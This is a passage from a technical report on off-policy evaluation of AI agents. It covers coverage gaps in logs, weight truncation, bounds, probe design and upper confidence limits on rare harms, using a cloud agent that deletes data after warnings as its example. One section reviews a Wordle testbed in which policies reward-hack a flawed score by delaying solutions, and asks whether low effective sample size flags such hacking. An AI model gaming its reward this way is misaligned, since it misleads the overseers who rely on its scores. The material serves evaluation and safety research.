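**Balance after weighting.** Weighting should change how often the agent takes each action, but not how the environment responds. In all three versions, 40% of the logged jobs with direct work met a warning, so the weighted share should also be 40%, but with the structural gap it is 25%. Unlike the mean weight, this comparison also works with self-normalised weights. It can detect an imbalance only in features that the log records and the evaluator thinks to compare. The third log passes this check, and its only signs of trouble are the low propensity and the few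 jobs that dominate.

**A parametric bootstrap.** Wang and colleagues go further and estimate how large an error poor coverage causes. Their procedure tests the weighted estimator in a simulated world where the right answer is known:

1. Fit models to the logs for the starting situations, the old policy's choices and the outcomes.
2. Treat these models as the truth, and calculate the new policy's result from them with the g-formula.
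3. Simulate many logs of the same size as the real one, with the old policy making the choices.
4. Calculate the weighted estimate from each simulated log.
5. Subtract the answer in step 2 from the average of these estimates.

The difference is the bias caused by gaps in coverage. Wang and colleagues split it into two parts. The structural part is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the rest is due to the limited size of the log. They present the method for a single treatment decision but note that it extends to treatments over time. Analysts can also use it to see how much bias a change to the weights would add. For example, a variable may strongly influence the old policy's choices but barely affect the outcome. Leaving it out of the propensity model introduces a little confounding but may remove a larger error from extreme weights.

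The simulated world needs an outcome model, but in a structural gap the logs contain no data for fitting one. Under the earlier assumption that proceeding after a warning adds only 0.1 points of risk, the g-formula gives 0.50% for the new cloud agent. Weighting gives 0.30%, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is −0.20 points. The real bias is −1.80 points, so the bootstrap correctly detects the problem but estimates it at one-ninth of its real size.

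When gaps in the logs arise by chance, the evaluator should check the spread of the simulated estimates as well as their average. If the old agent proceeds after 0.1% of warnings and the models are right, the average bias is zero, but about three-quarters of the simulated logs produce estimates near 0.3%.

### Thin coverage over many decisions

Each decision is another chance for coverage to fail. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated HIV patients over 40 time points, with a treatment decision at every fifth. Patients with low CD4 counts were more likely to start treatment, and those who started never stopped. To reduce coverage, Spreafico made a chosen share of patients start automatically once their count fell below a threshold, which left few untreated patients in poor health. Each scenario had 1,000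 simulated datasets of 50 to 1,000 patients.

Treatment improved survival, but when 90% or 95% of patients started treatment automatically and the threshold was high, patients who were never treated appeared to live longer than those always treated, especially in small samples. This reversal, like the one in the cloud logs, occurred because the data lacked most of the cases that would have shown the untreated group's worse survival. With 1,000 patients and only 20% starting automatically, the average survival curves were close to the truth.

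Spreafico looked more closely at a scenario with 500 patients in which 90% started automatically below a count of 400. The mean weight moved away from 1, and the largest weights often exceeded 20. Both signs grew worse later in follow-up, as patients died and fewer remained. A common response is to truncate the weights, replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme values. Truncating at the 5th and 95th percentiles made the weights look much better, but moved the average estimate of the main treatment effect, whose true value was −1.5 on the log-odds scale, from −1.82 to −0.27. An evaluator should therefore run the checks on the original weights. (The next section covers truncation and other remedies.)

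Larger samples reduced the errors but did not remove them. The propensity model is probably a reason, along with thin coverage. Spreafico modeled the propensities as a smooth curve in the CD4 count, which cannot reproduce a sudden jump in treatment at the threshold, however many patients are in the sample.

### Good-looking weights for language models

Landesberg and Narayan tested weighting on logs of 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote the logged responses. The study covered this model and the four other policies in the table below. A cheap model judged every response, and the study treated GPT-5's scores as the truth.

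Raw importance weights were useless for three of the four new policies because the effective sample sizes were below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights by replacing each one with a weight that depends only on the response's judge score and rises or falls steadily with it. They then mixed the rising, falling and constant versions to minimise the variance.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage |
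|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately confusing answers | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The stabilised weights look excellent, but the estimates ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Scoring new responses from each policy, with the judge's scores calibrated to GPT-5's, ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

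Part of the failure came from stabilising the weights, which pulled every estimate towards the old model's result and left little information about how the policies differ. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights, which average 1, have a standard deviation of only 0.22. The weighted average can then differ from the old model's average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the scores.

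Landesberg and Narayan blame two problems that they can't fully separate. One is the error in recomputed probabilities described earlier, which kept the near-identical policy in the first row at 26% before stabilisation. The other is coverage, which they propose a new way to measure.

#### Target-typicality coverage

Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged responses that look typical of the new model. The evaluator computes each logged response's average negative log-probability per token under the new model, which is higher for less typical responses. A response counts as typical if its value falls below a cut-off, which is set so that 90% of the new model's own responses fall below it. If the new model were identical to the old one, coverage would be 90%.

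Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only if this share is at least 0.70. In their test, only the near-identical policy passed. Their argument rests on a lower bound for the standard error of any estimate that weights outcomes:

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β*n*) × √(1 + χ²).

Here *n* is the number of logged episodes. For any set of episodes, α is the share of the new policy's episodes that fall in the set, and β is the same share for the old policy. The outcomes in the set have a standard deviation of at least σ, and χ² measures how unevenly the old policy covers the set. The bound grows without limit as β approaches zero, and no adjustment to the weights can avoid the bound while keeping the estimate unbiased.

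In the cloud example, the formula gives a bound close to the actual standard error if the chosen set is the jobs in which the agent proceeds after a warning. These are 18% of the new agent's jobs and 3% of the old agent's. With 10,000 jobs, the bound is 0.34 percentage points and the actual standard error is 0.37. If the old agent proceeded after only 0.1% of warnings, the bound would be 3.4 points, which is larger than the harm rate of 2.1%.

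Typical responses are a riskier choice of set for safety work. Suppose the old cloud agent never proceeds after a warning and each action counts as one token. Target-typicality coverage is then 83%, well above the threshold, even though the logs contain nothing about the new agent's most dangerous habit. Coverage is high because the logs cover most of what the new agent typically does, and the measure doesn't account for which actions cause harm. An evaluator can avoid this problem by applying the bound to the actions most likely to cause harm, such as deletions after a warning.

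The threshold is specific to the test. Landesberg and Narayan set it so that about 5,000 logged responses could reveal a difference of about 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The cloud agent's harm rate rises by only 0.014, which is smaller than that difference. Coverage also predicts the size of the error poorly. For the larger model, the formula implies that 19% coverage would on its own only double the standard error, but the study reports a 24-fold total increase. The increase was 61-fold for the policy with a different prompt, even though its coverage was better. Most of the increase must come from uneven coverage within the set of typical responses, though errors in the recomputed probabilities may have inflated it.

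### Choosing the best of many responses

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubt about probabilities for a method in which a model writes *N* responses and a scoring model picks the best. The new policy uses the same model as the old one and can't produce anything that the old one couldn't, so there are no structural gaps. The importance weight depends only on how a logged response ranks among other responses to the same prompt, which the evaluator can estimate by sampling more responses. At *N* = 256, a response better than 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, the best has a weight near 256, and an average one has a weight of almost zero.

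The logs were 3,973 school mathematics problems with one graded response each.

| Responses to choose from | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 (the old policy) | 3,973 |
| 256 | about 25 |
| 512 | about 10 |

At *N* = 512, only 0.5% of the problems had any weight. A developer could make this change without retraining the model, and it would make almost the whole log irrelevant. At *N* = 256, 95% confidence intervals from the doubly robust estimator contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the models. Intervals from weighting alone did so in 92% to 95%, but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

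### Does poor coverage signal bad behaviour?

If a harmful new policy tends to behave unlike the old one, a collapse in effective sample size might be a warning. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests this idea on reward hacking, where a model raises the score it is trained on while doing worse at the real task. A small language model played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from coloured clues, with 156 permitted words. The flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, so a policy could score well by delaying the solution. One hacking policy solved more games than the logging policy (64.5% against 58%) but took longer, so it scored lower on a measure that also rewards speed.

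The logs recorded 2,000 games played by a well-behaved policy that chose a word at random 15% of the time. This gave every permitted word a known, positive probability, which ruled out structural gaps. The study also measured how often each new policy chose words that the logging policy would play only when choosing at random.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Words played only at random in the logs |
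|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 64% | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed score but not hacking | 48% | 2% |
| Worse on both the score and the task | 12% | 12% |
| Much better player | 3% | 1% |
| Apparent hacker, later reclassified | 0% | 12% |
| Three reward-hacking policies | 0% | 15–16% |

All three hacking policies had an effective sample size that rounded to zero at two decimal places. So did a policy that had initially passed the test for hacking but had almost no effect on the task when retrained. The much better player fell below the study's 5% reliability threshold, while the policy that was worse at everything was above it. A low effective sample size therefore showed that a policy had moved away from the logs, but not whether it had become better or worse. For the three policies above the threshold, the estimated scores were within about 0.015 of the real ones.

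The last column separates the groups better, but this is reported only as a candidate pattern. A fairer test compared one hacking policy with a harmless one whose weights varied about as much. None of six log-based measures, including effective sample size, met the study's preset standard for detecting hacking rather than just distance from the old policy.

The study used one random seed, one small model and one flawed score. Seven attempts to produce hacking through ordinary reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hacking policies to imitate a scripted player. This may have made them unusually easy to tell apart from the logging policy. The author did not build a policy that hacks using only words the logging policy often plays. Such a policy might have a high effective sample size and look no different from a harmless one.

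## What can be concluded when coverage is poor

An evaluator who finds a gap in the logs can cap the extreme weights, ask an easier question, report a range instead of a single number, or collect the missing data. In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) describe changing the sample or the intervention as trading closeness to the original question for a question the data can answer. They recommend making that trade systematically.

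The survey by Chen and colleagues describes nine such fallbacks from across the sciences. If the new policy can take even one step that the old one can't, absolute continuity fails, which means that some episodes possible under the new policy are impossible under the old one. The survey goes too far in stating that the two distributions over episodes are then mutually singular, which would mean that the policies have essentially no episodes in common. If the old cloud agent always asks after a warning, it could still have produced 82% of the new agent's jobs, and the survey's own measure of overlap, which is 0 for singular distributions and 1 for identical ones, is 0.63. The logs therefore still support a valid estimate for the 82%, and only the other 18% needs special treatment.

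### Truncating the weights

Truncation replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap, so a few episodes can't dominate the estimate. In the running example, where the old agent proceeds after 10% of warnings, the largest weight (8) belongs to some of the most dangerous jobs. The table shows how a cap affects the estimate from 10,000 jobs. Total error combines the bias with the standard error.

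| Cap | Average estimate | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.70% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.30% | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.90% | 0.12 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.57% | 0.07 | 1.54 |

A cap of 4 nearly halves the standard error, but it also removes more than a third of the harm from the estimate. Truncation only lowers weights, and an episode can't have negative harm, so the bias always makes the new agent look safer. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of online advertising, shows that for an outcome between 0 and 1, this bias is at most 1 minus the mean of the truncated weights. With a cap of 4 that mean is 0.92, so the true harm rate could be anywhere from 1.30% to 9.30%, before allowing for sampling error.

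Many analysts use a fixed cap such as 10 or 20. Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, object that larger datasets generally need less truncation. They choose the cap that minimizes the estimated squared bias plus variance, using a model of the outcomes to estimate the bias. For the cloud agent, an evaluator who knew the true bias and variance would choose a cap of about 7.6 with 10,000 jobs, which is hardly any truncation, and about 4 with 500 jobs. With 500 jobs, the cap reduces the total error from 1.64 to 1.19 points, but the average estimate is only 1.30%. Squared error penalizes underestimating harm no more than overestimating it, so it is a poor criterion for a release decision. In Bembom and van der Laan's simulations, the method also typically improved efficiency by only 1% to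 15%.

Xu, Gruber and van der Laan (2026), in *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, start with heavy truncation and relax it one step at a time. If a step raises the estimate, they accept it only if the lower confidence limit rises too. They also exclude light truncation when its results are too far from the heavily truncated estimate. Suppose an evaluator applies the stepping rule, without this exclusion, to the expected cloud counts and the caps in the table. With 10,000 jobs, the rule removes truncation altogether. With 500 jobs, it stops at a cap of 1 and an estimate of 0.57%, about a quarter of the true rate.

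Xu and colleagues also find that a simple floor works well in many of their simulations, which concern a single treatment decision. The floor raises any propensity below 5/(√*n* ln *n*) to that value, which is 0.54% for 10,000 jobs. If the old cloud agent proceeded after 0.1% of warnings, this floor would cut the weights of the most dangerous jobs by a factor of more than five, and the estimate would average 0.64%. An evaluator who truncates should therefore also report the untruncated estimate and the largest possible bias.

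### Asking an easier question

#### Leaving out what the logs don't cover

The evaluator can restrict the question to situations with good coverage. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) defines the covered region for a series of treatments as the starting situations from which every reachable continuation has adequate support. If the old cloud agent always asks after a warning, no job is in the covered region, because any job may run into a warning. The evaluator could instead report the new agent's harm rate in jobs without a warning, which is 0.2%. But nobody knows at submission which jobs those will be, so the developer couldn't limit the release to them.

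Restriction works better when the dividing line is known in advance. If some customers' accounts never triggered warnings, the developer could estimate the harm rate for those customers and release the new agent only to them. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, note that some researchers call such restrictions "moving the goalposts", and that the new question may not be the one that mattered.

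#### Evaluating a smaller change

Another option is to keep all the jobs but evaluate a policy closer to the old one. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number δ. If the old policy takes the action with probability π, the shifted policy takes it with probability

δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 25% becomes 33%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. In the running example, doubling the old agent's odds of proceeding after a warning raises that probability from 10% to 18% and the harm rate from 0.70% to 0.92%. The new agent's probability of 50% corresponds to δ = 9. By varying δ, the evaluator gets a single curve however many decisions an episode contains. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) consider the method especially useful for treatments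 at several time points, where positivity is more likely to fail.

Kennedy's method needs no positivity condition because a probability of 0 stays at 0 for any δ. So if the old cloud agent never proceeds after a warning, neither does any shifted version of it. The curve is flat at 0.43% and contains no information about the new agent's most dangerous behavior. Kennedy calls such effects more descriptive than prescriptive.

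A modified treatment policy changes the action that would otherwise have occurred, for example by cutting every person's exposure to a pollutant by a tenth. An evaluator could ask what would happen if an agent deleted 10% more files at a time than the old agent chose to. The evaluator can estimate this from the logs if batch sizes varied enough in similar situations. Koo and colleagues warn that even small changes can create combinations that don't appear in the data. In their study of pesticides, exposures to five of the seven classes rose and fell together, so few women had high exposure to one class and low exposure to another.

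When an agent makes several decisions, the answers to some substitute questions are easy to misread. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, compare two treatment plans using weights that adapt to poor coverage under either plan. They show that if the plans have too little common support, the result is zero even when the real effect is not. A developer could mistake that zero for evidence that two agents are equally safe.

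#### Making the new agent defer

A developer can base a release decision on an easier question if it releases the policy which that question describes. In the cloud example, the developer could add a rule that forces the new agent to ask a human after every warning. The old agent's logs cover everything this restricted agent would do. The restricted agent's harm rate is 0.48%, far below the new agent's 2.10% without the rule. It is slightly above the old agent's 0.43% because the new agent works directly more often and so encounters more warnings.

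This estimate holds only if software outside the model enforces the rule and recognises every situation the logs don't cover. The human reviewers must also respond as they did in the logs, but they might check each request less carefully because warnings would appear in 36% of jobs instead of 30%.

Having the new agent defer to the current one can also make it possible to compare them when neither agent's harm rate can be estimated. Suppose both agents use an archive command that is missing from the logs. If they use it in the same situations, its unknown risk cancels out of the difference between their harm rates. Li (2026) proves this for agents that make a single choice of tool in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*. Li also tested deferral on public tool-calling tasks after removing a quarter of the options from the logs. The new agent kept the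 current agent's choice wherever the two disagreed and at least one of their choices was missing from the logs. The data then determined the difference between the agents in all five runs. When the new agent instead abstained whenever its own choice was missing, the data did not determine the difference in any run, because the current agent had sometimes used a missing tool.

This fallback also keeps the current system's risks, and it doesn't remove sampling error. In Li's 15 runs on public tasks, the conservative confidence limits never showed that a new policy was better.

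### Reporting a range

If the developer wants to release the new agent without a deferral rule, the evaluator can keep the original question and calculate the lowest and highest answers that fit the data. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a covered part and an uncovered part, then estimates the first by weighting and bounds the second. When the old cloud agent never proceeds after a warning, the covered part contributes 0.30 percentage points to the harm rate. The uncovered part is 18% of the new agent's jobs, and anywhere from none to all of these could end in harm. The harm rate therefore lies between 0.30% and 18.3%.

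This range contains the true 2.10% and requires no assumptions about the missing action, but it also contains the old agent's 0.43%, so it can't show which agent is safer. Its width equals the uncovered share of jobs. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) similarly finds that such bounds are informative when the uncovered group is small relative to the effect. To keep the upper end below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the uncovered share to about 0.7%. This is harder for longer jobs, because with ten independent rounds of the same decisions, 86% of jobs would include at least one uncovered action.

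#### Narrowing the range with assumptions

A modest assumption is sometimes enough for a decision. After a warning, asking a human leads to harm in 1% of jobs. Suppose that proceeding alone is at least as dangerous. The lower end of the new agent's range then rises from 0.30% to 0.48%, above the old agent's 0.43%. The evaluator can conclude that the new agent is more dangerous than the old one, though not by how much.

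To lower the upper end, Khan and colleagues assume that the chance of harm from an action changes smoothly between similar situations. Formally, for any two situations *x*₁ and *x*₂,

|μ(*x*₁) − μ(*x*₂)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂),

where μ is the chance of harm if the agent takes the action, *d* is the distance between the situations, and *L* is the largest change allowed per unit of distance. This is called Lipschitz continuity. The highest possible risk in an uncovered situation is then the lowest value of μ + *Ld* calculated from any covered one.

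Suppose each warning had a severity from 0 to 10, and the old agent proceeded alone only at severity 2 or below, with a 4% chance of harm at severity 2. If each further unit of severity can change the risk by at most 2 points, the risk at severity 6 is at most 4 + 4 × 2 = 12%. If the new agent proceeds at severities above 2 in 15% of its jobs, and the average severity in those jobs is 6, they can add at most 1.8 points to its harm rate. Without a limit on how much the risk can change, they could add up to 15 points. With a limit of 5 points per unit, they can add at most 3.6. Khan and colleagues recommend varying this limit, *L*, to show how strongly the conclusion depends on it.

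#### What would justify a smoothness assumption

Choosing a distance requires knowledge of the domain. Severity might be a reasonable measure if it reflects how many systems use a volume. A distance between text representations is harder to defend, because two texts that differ only by a negation can have similar representations.

The covered data can show that *L* is too small, but not that it is large enough elsewhere. Khan and colleagues tested this on a yeast dataset with 1,299 observations, drawing samples of different sizes. With *L* = 2, the fitted model satisfied the assumption in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 but only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. A false assumption can therefore pass unless the sample is very large. *L* = 5 always passed, but it allows completely different outcomes for two cases that differ by 0.2 on a single variable scaled from 0 to 1.

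The smoothness assumption is especially doubtful at the boundaries that create gaps in agent logs, because developers add warnings and filters where they expect the risk to jump. Suppose the old cloud agent never proceeded after a warning. The evaluator would then have to extrapolate from jobs without warnings, where proceeding has a 0.2% chance of harm. Assuming that a warning adds at most 1 point would give an upper limit of 0.52% on the harm rate. The warning adds 9.8 points, so the true rate is four times that limit.

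Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for these bounds to future work. Koo and colleagues provide them for modified treatment policies, and also treat thinly covered actions as uncovered. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated rate, while intervals from a standard method that assumed positivity contained it less often than they should. On the pesticide data, the two methods led to different conclusions about whether a poorly covered change in exposure affects the risk of high blood pressure.

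### Collecting the missing data

#### Randomness in the old agent

The old agent's logs would cover more actions if it sometimes chose at random. In Li's tool-choice study, the logging agents usually took a default action but chose at random in a fixed share of decisions, normally 30% but 5% in one test. They recorded the exact probability of each choice after the permission filters had run.

If the old cloud agent had proceeded after a random 2% of warnings instead of none, 10,000 jobs would include about 60 in which it proceeded after a warning. The evaluator could then estimate the new agent's harm rate with a standard error of 0.81 percentage points, instead of reporting a range 18 percentage points wide. Proceeding in those jobs would cause about five additional harmful deletions.

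The developer can sometimes explore without doing lasting damage. For example, the software could save a hidden copy of the data before each exploratory deletion and count the deletion as harmful if the customer later needs the data. The copy must not change what the agent sees or does, or the logs will record a different action. No such protection exists for an email the agent has already sent.

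#### Probes aimed at the gaps

CAD, the method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, plans a small number of extra runs, called probes, to fill gaps in existing logs. It measures the mismatch between the data and the new policy by

Ψ = Σ *d*_new(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *d*_new is how often the new policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *q* is how often that pair occurs in the logs and probes combined. Ψ is 1 when the two match perfectly and grows without limit as *q* approaches zero for a pair the new policy produces. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/*n*, where *n* is the number of episodes. CAD chooses the probes that minimise Ψ, runs some of them, updates its model of the environment and plans again, usually for three rounds.

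Probes have to follow the environment's rules, so they can't start in whatever situation the developer wants to test. Suppose the old cloud agent never proceeded after a warning, and the developer can add 500 probes to its 10,000 jobs. A probe can't start at a warning, so the best it can do is work directly, which leads to a warning 40% of the time, and then proceed. This yields about 200 of the missing cases and, counting only the final decision, reduces Ψ from infinity to 2.4. Running the new agent itself 500 times yields 90 such cases and a Ψ of 4.5. But the designed probes would also cause more harmful deletions, about 21 compared with about 11 from the new agent's own runs. CAD doesn't limit the harm its probes do.

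Li and colleagues tested CAD with logs of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The new policy was an automated driver trained in simulation. They ran all the probes in a simulator and estimated the average penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, multiplied by 100) over 50 repetitions.

| Logs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | Running the new policy | CAD |
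|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 50 probes, CAD's error was less than half that of running the new policy. With 200 probes, the two errors were nearly equal, and with fewer logs and 100 probes, running the new policy did slightly better. CAD therefore seems most useful when the developer can run only a few probes.

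The test only partly resembles a study of rare harms by a text agent. The researchers reduced each traffic situation to 12 measurements and grouped these into 40 clusters, which would be much harder with a long conversation. Their measure also discounts later penalties, so a collision two seconds into a run counts about an eighth as much as one at the start. They leave designing probes for rare, very bad outcomes to future work.

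#### Limiting the harm of exploration

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents SCOPE, a method that looks for the most informative data-collection policy whose expected cost is at most a chosen multiple of the new policy's. In simulated grid worlds, with the multiple set to 1, an episode under SCOPE cost about 15% less than one under the new policy. A method that ignored cost was slightly more accurate for the same number of episodes, but each episode cost about 60% more. SCOPE matched the accuracy of running the new policy at 42.5% of the total cost.

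SCOPE's limit is hard to use for a release decision because the new policy's harm rate is unknown and may be unacceptably high. *SaVeR* (2024) instead keeps expected performance during data collection close to that of the policy already in use. Suppose the cloud developer accepts 10% more harmful deletions than the old agent's 43 in 10,000 jobs, or 4.3 more. Proceeding after a warning raises the risk of harm by 9 percentage points, so the developer could run about 48 exploratory jobs. But the developer doesn't know that increase in advance. If every exploratory job might end in harm, the developer can run only four at first, then allow more as evidence accumulates that the risk is lower.

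#### Releasing in random stages

In a staged rollout, the developer assigns a random 1% of jobs to the new agent, then perhaps 10% and then half, and stops if harmful deletions exceed a preset limit. Coverage is no longer a problem because the new agent generates its own data. Random assignment also makes its jobs comparable with the old agent's, whereas customers who volunteer for early access might have unusually simple or demanding accounts.

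The new cloud agent would proceed after a warning in about 18 of its first 100 jobs and cause about two harmful deletions. One hundred jobs are too few to measure a 2% harm rate precisely, but enough to detect a rate near the 18.3% worst case. Small rollout stages can still miss harms that appear only when the agent handles most of the traffic.

The developer can reduce the risk further by releasing the new agent with the deferral rule and lifting the rule after a random 2% of warnings. In 10,000 jobs, the agent would then proceed alone about 36 times after a warning, causing about three more harmful deletions than if the rule always applied.

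## Confidence limits for rare harms

A best estimate is a poor basis for a release decision because it is often too low. Suppose the cloud developer will release the new agent only if it causes harm in fewer than 2% of jobs. The true rate is 2.10%, and the weighted estimate from 10,000 logged jobs has a standard error of 0.37 points. Almost 40% of such logs would give an estimate below 2%, and the developer would wrongly release the agent. A 95% upper limit falls below the true rate in at most 5% of logs, so releasing the agent only if that limit is below 2% would keep the risk of this mistake to at most 5%.

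### Limits that allow for large weights

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence limit on a new policy's return, a score from 0 to 1 where higher is better. For harms, we need an upper limit instead. The method multiplies each logged return by its importance weight, then uses a concentration inequality to turn the average of these values into a limit. The limit is valid whatever the shape of the values' distribution, provided that they have a known maximum.

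Importance weights can make that maximum very large. In a 20-step version of the Mountain Car driving task, the largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the maximum, gave a lower limit of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative.

Thomas and colleagues therefore replace every weighted return above a cap *c* with *c*. This can only lower the average, so a lower limit for the capped values is also a lower limit for the true performance. With a single cap, the performance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

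*m* − 7*c* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1)) − √(2*V* ln(2/δ) / *n*),

where *m* and *V* are the mean and variance of the capped values and *n* is the number of episodes. A high cap widens the margin, while a low one reduces *m*. The analyst must fix the cap without looking at the data used for the limit, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on a twentieth of the log and apply the formula to the rest. On Mountain Car, the best cap was around 100 and the limit was 0.154, against an average weighted return of 0.191.

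The guarantee still requires a lot of data. In a simulation built from a large company's website records, a new advertising policy earned 0.086 clicks per visitor and the old one earned 0.0765. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took data from 2 million logged visitors.

### Reversing the limit for harm

Capping the weights lowers the estimated average, and so do gaps in coverage. A lower limit on return stays valid when the average is too low, and Thomas and colleagues prove that their limit holds even if the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions. But a release decision needs an upper limit on harm, and an evaluator who replaces return with harm in this method gets only a lower limit.

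One solution is to define the return as 1 for a job that ends without harm and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the lower limit on this return from 1 gives an upper limit on harm. Anything missing from the logs then counts as harmful. The table compares this with two simpler limits for 10,000 cloud jobs. The true rate is 2.10% in both columns.

| 95% upper limit on the new agent's harm rate | Old agent proceeds after 10% of warnings | Old agent never proceeds after a warning |
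|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Formula applied to weighted harms, with the largest weight as *c* | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Formula applied to weighted harmless jobs | 5.8% | 20.0% |

Only the bottom row is valid in both columns. The 20.0% is the 18.3% worst case from the previous section plus an allowance for sampling error. But this method needs many more jobs to give a low limit, because the allowance depends on how much the weights vary across all jobs, including the harmless ones. The developer would need about 100 billion jobs to get the limit down to 1 in 100,000 this way. An evaluator who knows that coverage is complete and that no weight exceeds 8 can use the middle row instead.

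### Intervals that are too narrow

Most analysts use less demanding intervals. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the logged episodes, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies across them. An influence-function interval is based on the variance of the individual episodes' contributions to the estimate. Neither can account for an important episode that could have appeared in the log but didn't.

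In the version of the cloud example where the old agent proceeds after 0.1% of warnings, 74% of logs contain no harmful deletion after a warning. Bootstrap samples from these logs can't contain one either, so the upper limit would be about 0.4%. A nominal 95% limit would fall below the true rate of 2.10% about three-quarters of the time. The limit based on harmless jobs, with the weights capped at 1.7, would be about 20%.

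Tran, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust variance estimation and inference for causal effect estimation*, confirm in simulations that influence-function intervals can contain the truth far less often than they should when coverage is poor. They instead use a model of outcomes to calculate the variance as an average over what would happen under the new policy, dividing by the old policy's probabilities. An action the old policy rarely takes then adds to the variance even if the log contains no example of it. For the cloud log, even if the evaluator's model put the risk of harm from proceeding after a warning at only 1%, a tenth of the real risk, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, some 20 times the bootstrap's.

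Tran and colleagues' intervals were wider than necessary, and the researchers recommend the method partly as a "red flag" that the data are insufficient to answer the question. They also propose a modified bootstrap, whose intervals contained the true value at close to the stated rate. In these simulations, the model of treatment had the correct form. An evaluator who estimates an old agent's probabilities can't assume that their model does too.

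### When the logs contain no harm

If an agent's true harm rate is *p*, the chance of no harm in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 harmless episodes, the limit is about 0.03%.

This limit applies only to the agent that did the jobs. Suppose the old cloud agent's 10,000 jobs had all ended without harm. The agent proceeded alone after a warning in only about 300 of them, so the limit for that group is 3/300, or 1%. The new agent proceeds alone after a warning in 18% of its jobs, so these jobs could contribute up to 0.18 percentage points to its harm rate, six times the 0.03% limit calculated from all 10,000 jobs.

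The other groups don't raise this limit. Because the log contains no harms, the expected number of harms across all groups is limited to about three, and the worst case for the new agent is that all three fall in the group whose share grows most. If the risk of proceeding might also depend on whether the agent began with direct work, the relevant group has 200 jobs and a weight of 8, and the limit becomes 0.24%.

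| How often the old agent proceeds after a warning | Logged cases, all harmless | Limit for these cases | Contribution to the new agent's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 1% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% | 11% |
| Never | 0 | 100% | 18% |

To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 jobs, the developer would need about 300,000 jobs by the new agent, none of them harmful. With the old agent's logs and a largest group weight of 6, the developer would need 1.8 million. The new agent must also be considerably safer than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were 1 in a million, it would complete 300,000 jobs without harm 74% of the time, but at 1 in 200,000 only 22% of the time.

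### Choosing among many candidates

Developers often use the same logs to compare several versions of an agent, then report the estimate for the version that looks safest. Suppose ten versions all have a true harm rate of 2.10%, and their estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.37 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 1.5%. If the evaluator calculates a separate 95% upper limit for each version, there is a 40% chance that at least one limit is below the true rate. Versions tested on the same log share some of their errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The evaluator can correct for the selection by calculating a 99.5% limit for each of the ten versions, or by choosing a version using half of the log and calculating its limit from the other half.

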